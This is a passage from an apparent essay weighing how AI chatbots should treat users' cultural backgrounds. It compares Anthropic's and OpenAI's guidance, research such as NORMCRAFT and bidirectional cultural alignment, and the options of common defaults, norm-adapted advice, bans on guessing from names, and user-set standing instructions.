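Anthropic's equivalent is the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026. Under it, Claude should ask when a request is genuinely ambiguous and not assume too much about what a user really wants. Claude should also avoid concluding how old a user is from indirect or inconclusive signs. A migrant might want similar caution about her surname, but this guidance concerns only age. Claude should also be wary of flattening the world's cultural diversity, which could be a reason either to adapt to the nurse's Indian background or to avoid reducing her to it.

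General rules like these can't settle every case. The harder problem is that a model can't follow them if it doesn't notice that it is making an assumption. If it automatically treats a user who writes in Chinese as being in China, it won't state that assumption or ask where the user is. OpenAI could address this by adding an example to the Spec, such as a tax question that names no country. The Spec already uses short sample exchanges to explain difficult rules.

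### The case for a common default

Some of the arguments OpenAI makes for defaults in general also support ignoring a user's background. A default is what the assistant does when nobody has expressed a preference. OpenAI argues that defaults make a model's behaviour predictable, so that people can anticipate it and change it. It also points out that a model "rarely knows the user's full situation". A chatbot that treats everyone alike builds no ethnic profile that could leak, and it won't give two cousins different answers because of their surnames.

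This argument is good for questions that have the same answer everywhere, such as how a vaccine works. It is weaker in the case of the nurse's wedding gift, because users can easily change a default only if they can see it.

### The case for adapting

Those who want AI to adapt to culture can reply that good advice often depends on norms the user didn't mention. *NORMCRAFT* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who asks about sunscreen for a place where people also expect visitors to dress modestly. Advice only about sunscreen would be correct but could still leave the traveller embarrassed.

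Their system uses two models. The first, which they trained on 1,290 examples, writes down the norms relevant to a situation. The second, which they left unchanged, reads those norms and answers the user. When a small model answered 483 questions involving cultural norms, the system raised the share of answers that included at least one expected norm from 52.4% to 76.8%. Two human annotators who checked answers to 50 of the questions found a similar rise, from 51% to 73%. But they found a share of 75% when the first model had no special training and saw only three worked examples. Much of the gain may therefore come from making a model write down the relevant norms before it answers, which any developer could try.

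Zhang and colleagues accept that matching a reference norm doesn't make advice right for a particular person. They also warn that their system could treat a common practice as an obligation, and say users should be able to explain their circumstances, contest a norm and decline advice based on it. A woman who grew up in the sunscreen user's destination and now visits every summer may already know what her aunts think of her wearing shorts. She would lose little by reading one more sentence about clothing, but the risk is greater when the norm concerns whom she should marry.

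### The case against guessing from names and language

The instructions to the same system's first model include "Never infer someone's ethnicity, religion or cultural expectations from their name", and they apply the same rule to the language a person uses. Under these instructions, a location is evidence of the setting, but not of what everyone there believes. So the model may consider that a dinner is in Lahore, but it may not infer what a guest eats from his surname.

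Under the instructions for one group of questions, the model should describe two or three plausible cultural settings when a request doesn't identify one, and present each as a possibility rather than a fact about the user. For the nurse, it could write "If the couple's families expect Indian customs, ..." and then give a German alternative, so that she can recognise her own case without having to reveal it.

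Zhang and colleagues don't argue for the ban or test what happens without it, so their results are not evidence that it helps. But there are other arguments for it. Guesses based on names and languages are most often wrong about people who have moved or whose parents did, so a ban would protect the users most likely to be misjudged. It is also easy to explain to users and fairly easy to audit, since a tester can change the name and see whether the answer changes.

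The main objection to a ban is that it discards useful clues. Someone who asks in Icelandic about school holidays almost certainly means Iceland, and a chatbot that ignored that clue would be tiresome. Wang and Suresh's advice to treat language as a weak clue seems more sensible for such requests. A chatbot that is barred from guessing and doesn't ask also falls back on its default. Tonneau and colleagues' results suggest that an instruction alone may not enforce the ban.

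### The case for letting users set the terms

Users could also decide which norms a chatbot applies. In *Rethinking AI Cultural Alignment*, Bravansky, Trhlik and Barez (2025) criticize the usual practice of taking a country's values from surveys and trying to build them into a model. They argue that what people value depends on what the system is used for, so a patient may trust a medical AI but oppose a military one. They therefore want cultural alignment to be *bidirectional*, meaning that developers find out which values matter to people for each system, and users shape how they interact with it.

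They support this with an experiment in which GPT-4o answered 72 two-option survey questions as someone from the United States, China, Japan or India would. They scored how similar its answers were to those of real respondents, with higher scores meaning more similar. For China, the score was 0.60 when the model could give only the number of its choice, 0.68 when it reasoned first, and 0.65 when it expressed its view in another form, such as a blog post or a reply on a radio show. About 40% of the longer pieces for China took no clear side. The pattern was similar for the other three countries.

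This shows that a model's apparent culture depends on how people question it, which weakens the idea that a developer can permanently fit a model to a country. It doesn't show that users get better answers when they choose how to question the model. The researchers chose all three formats, no users took part, and every prompt named a single country.

The argument from autonomy is stronger than this evidence. The nurse knows better than any survey could show which norms she lives by and when, and the choice is hers, much as the tram driver was entitled to choose Moroccan law in his will. OpenAI gives a related reason for having its models follow instructions. If the models followed only the instructions they judged good for society, the company would be judging morality for everyone.

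Many chatbots already let people save standing instructions. The nurse could write, "For law and money, assume Germany. For family matters, tell me what both sides would expect." Writing this takes less than a minute, and she doesn't have to mention her religion or birthplace. The instruction is more accurate than any single label because it applies different communities' norms to different subjects. She can leave out the decision about her mother.

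But she will write such an instruction only if she knows that the chatbot assumes a country. Those most likely to need it include people who have just arrived and don't yet know which rules differ. A chatbot could raise the matter when it first becomes relevant. When the cook asks about unemployment insurance, it could reply, "Which country do you work in? I can assume the same country for other legal questions if you like." He can answer the question without taking up the offer.
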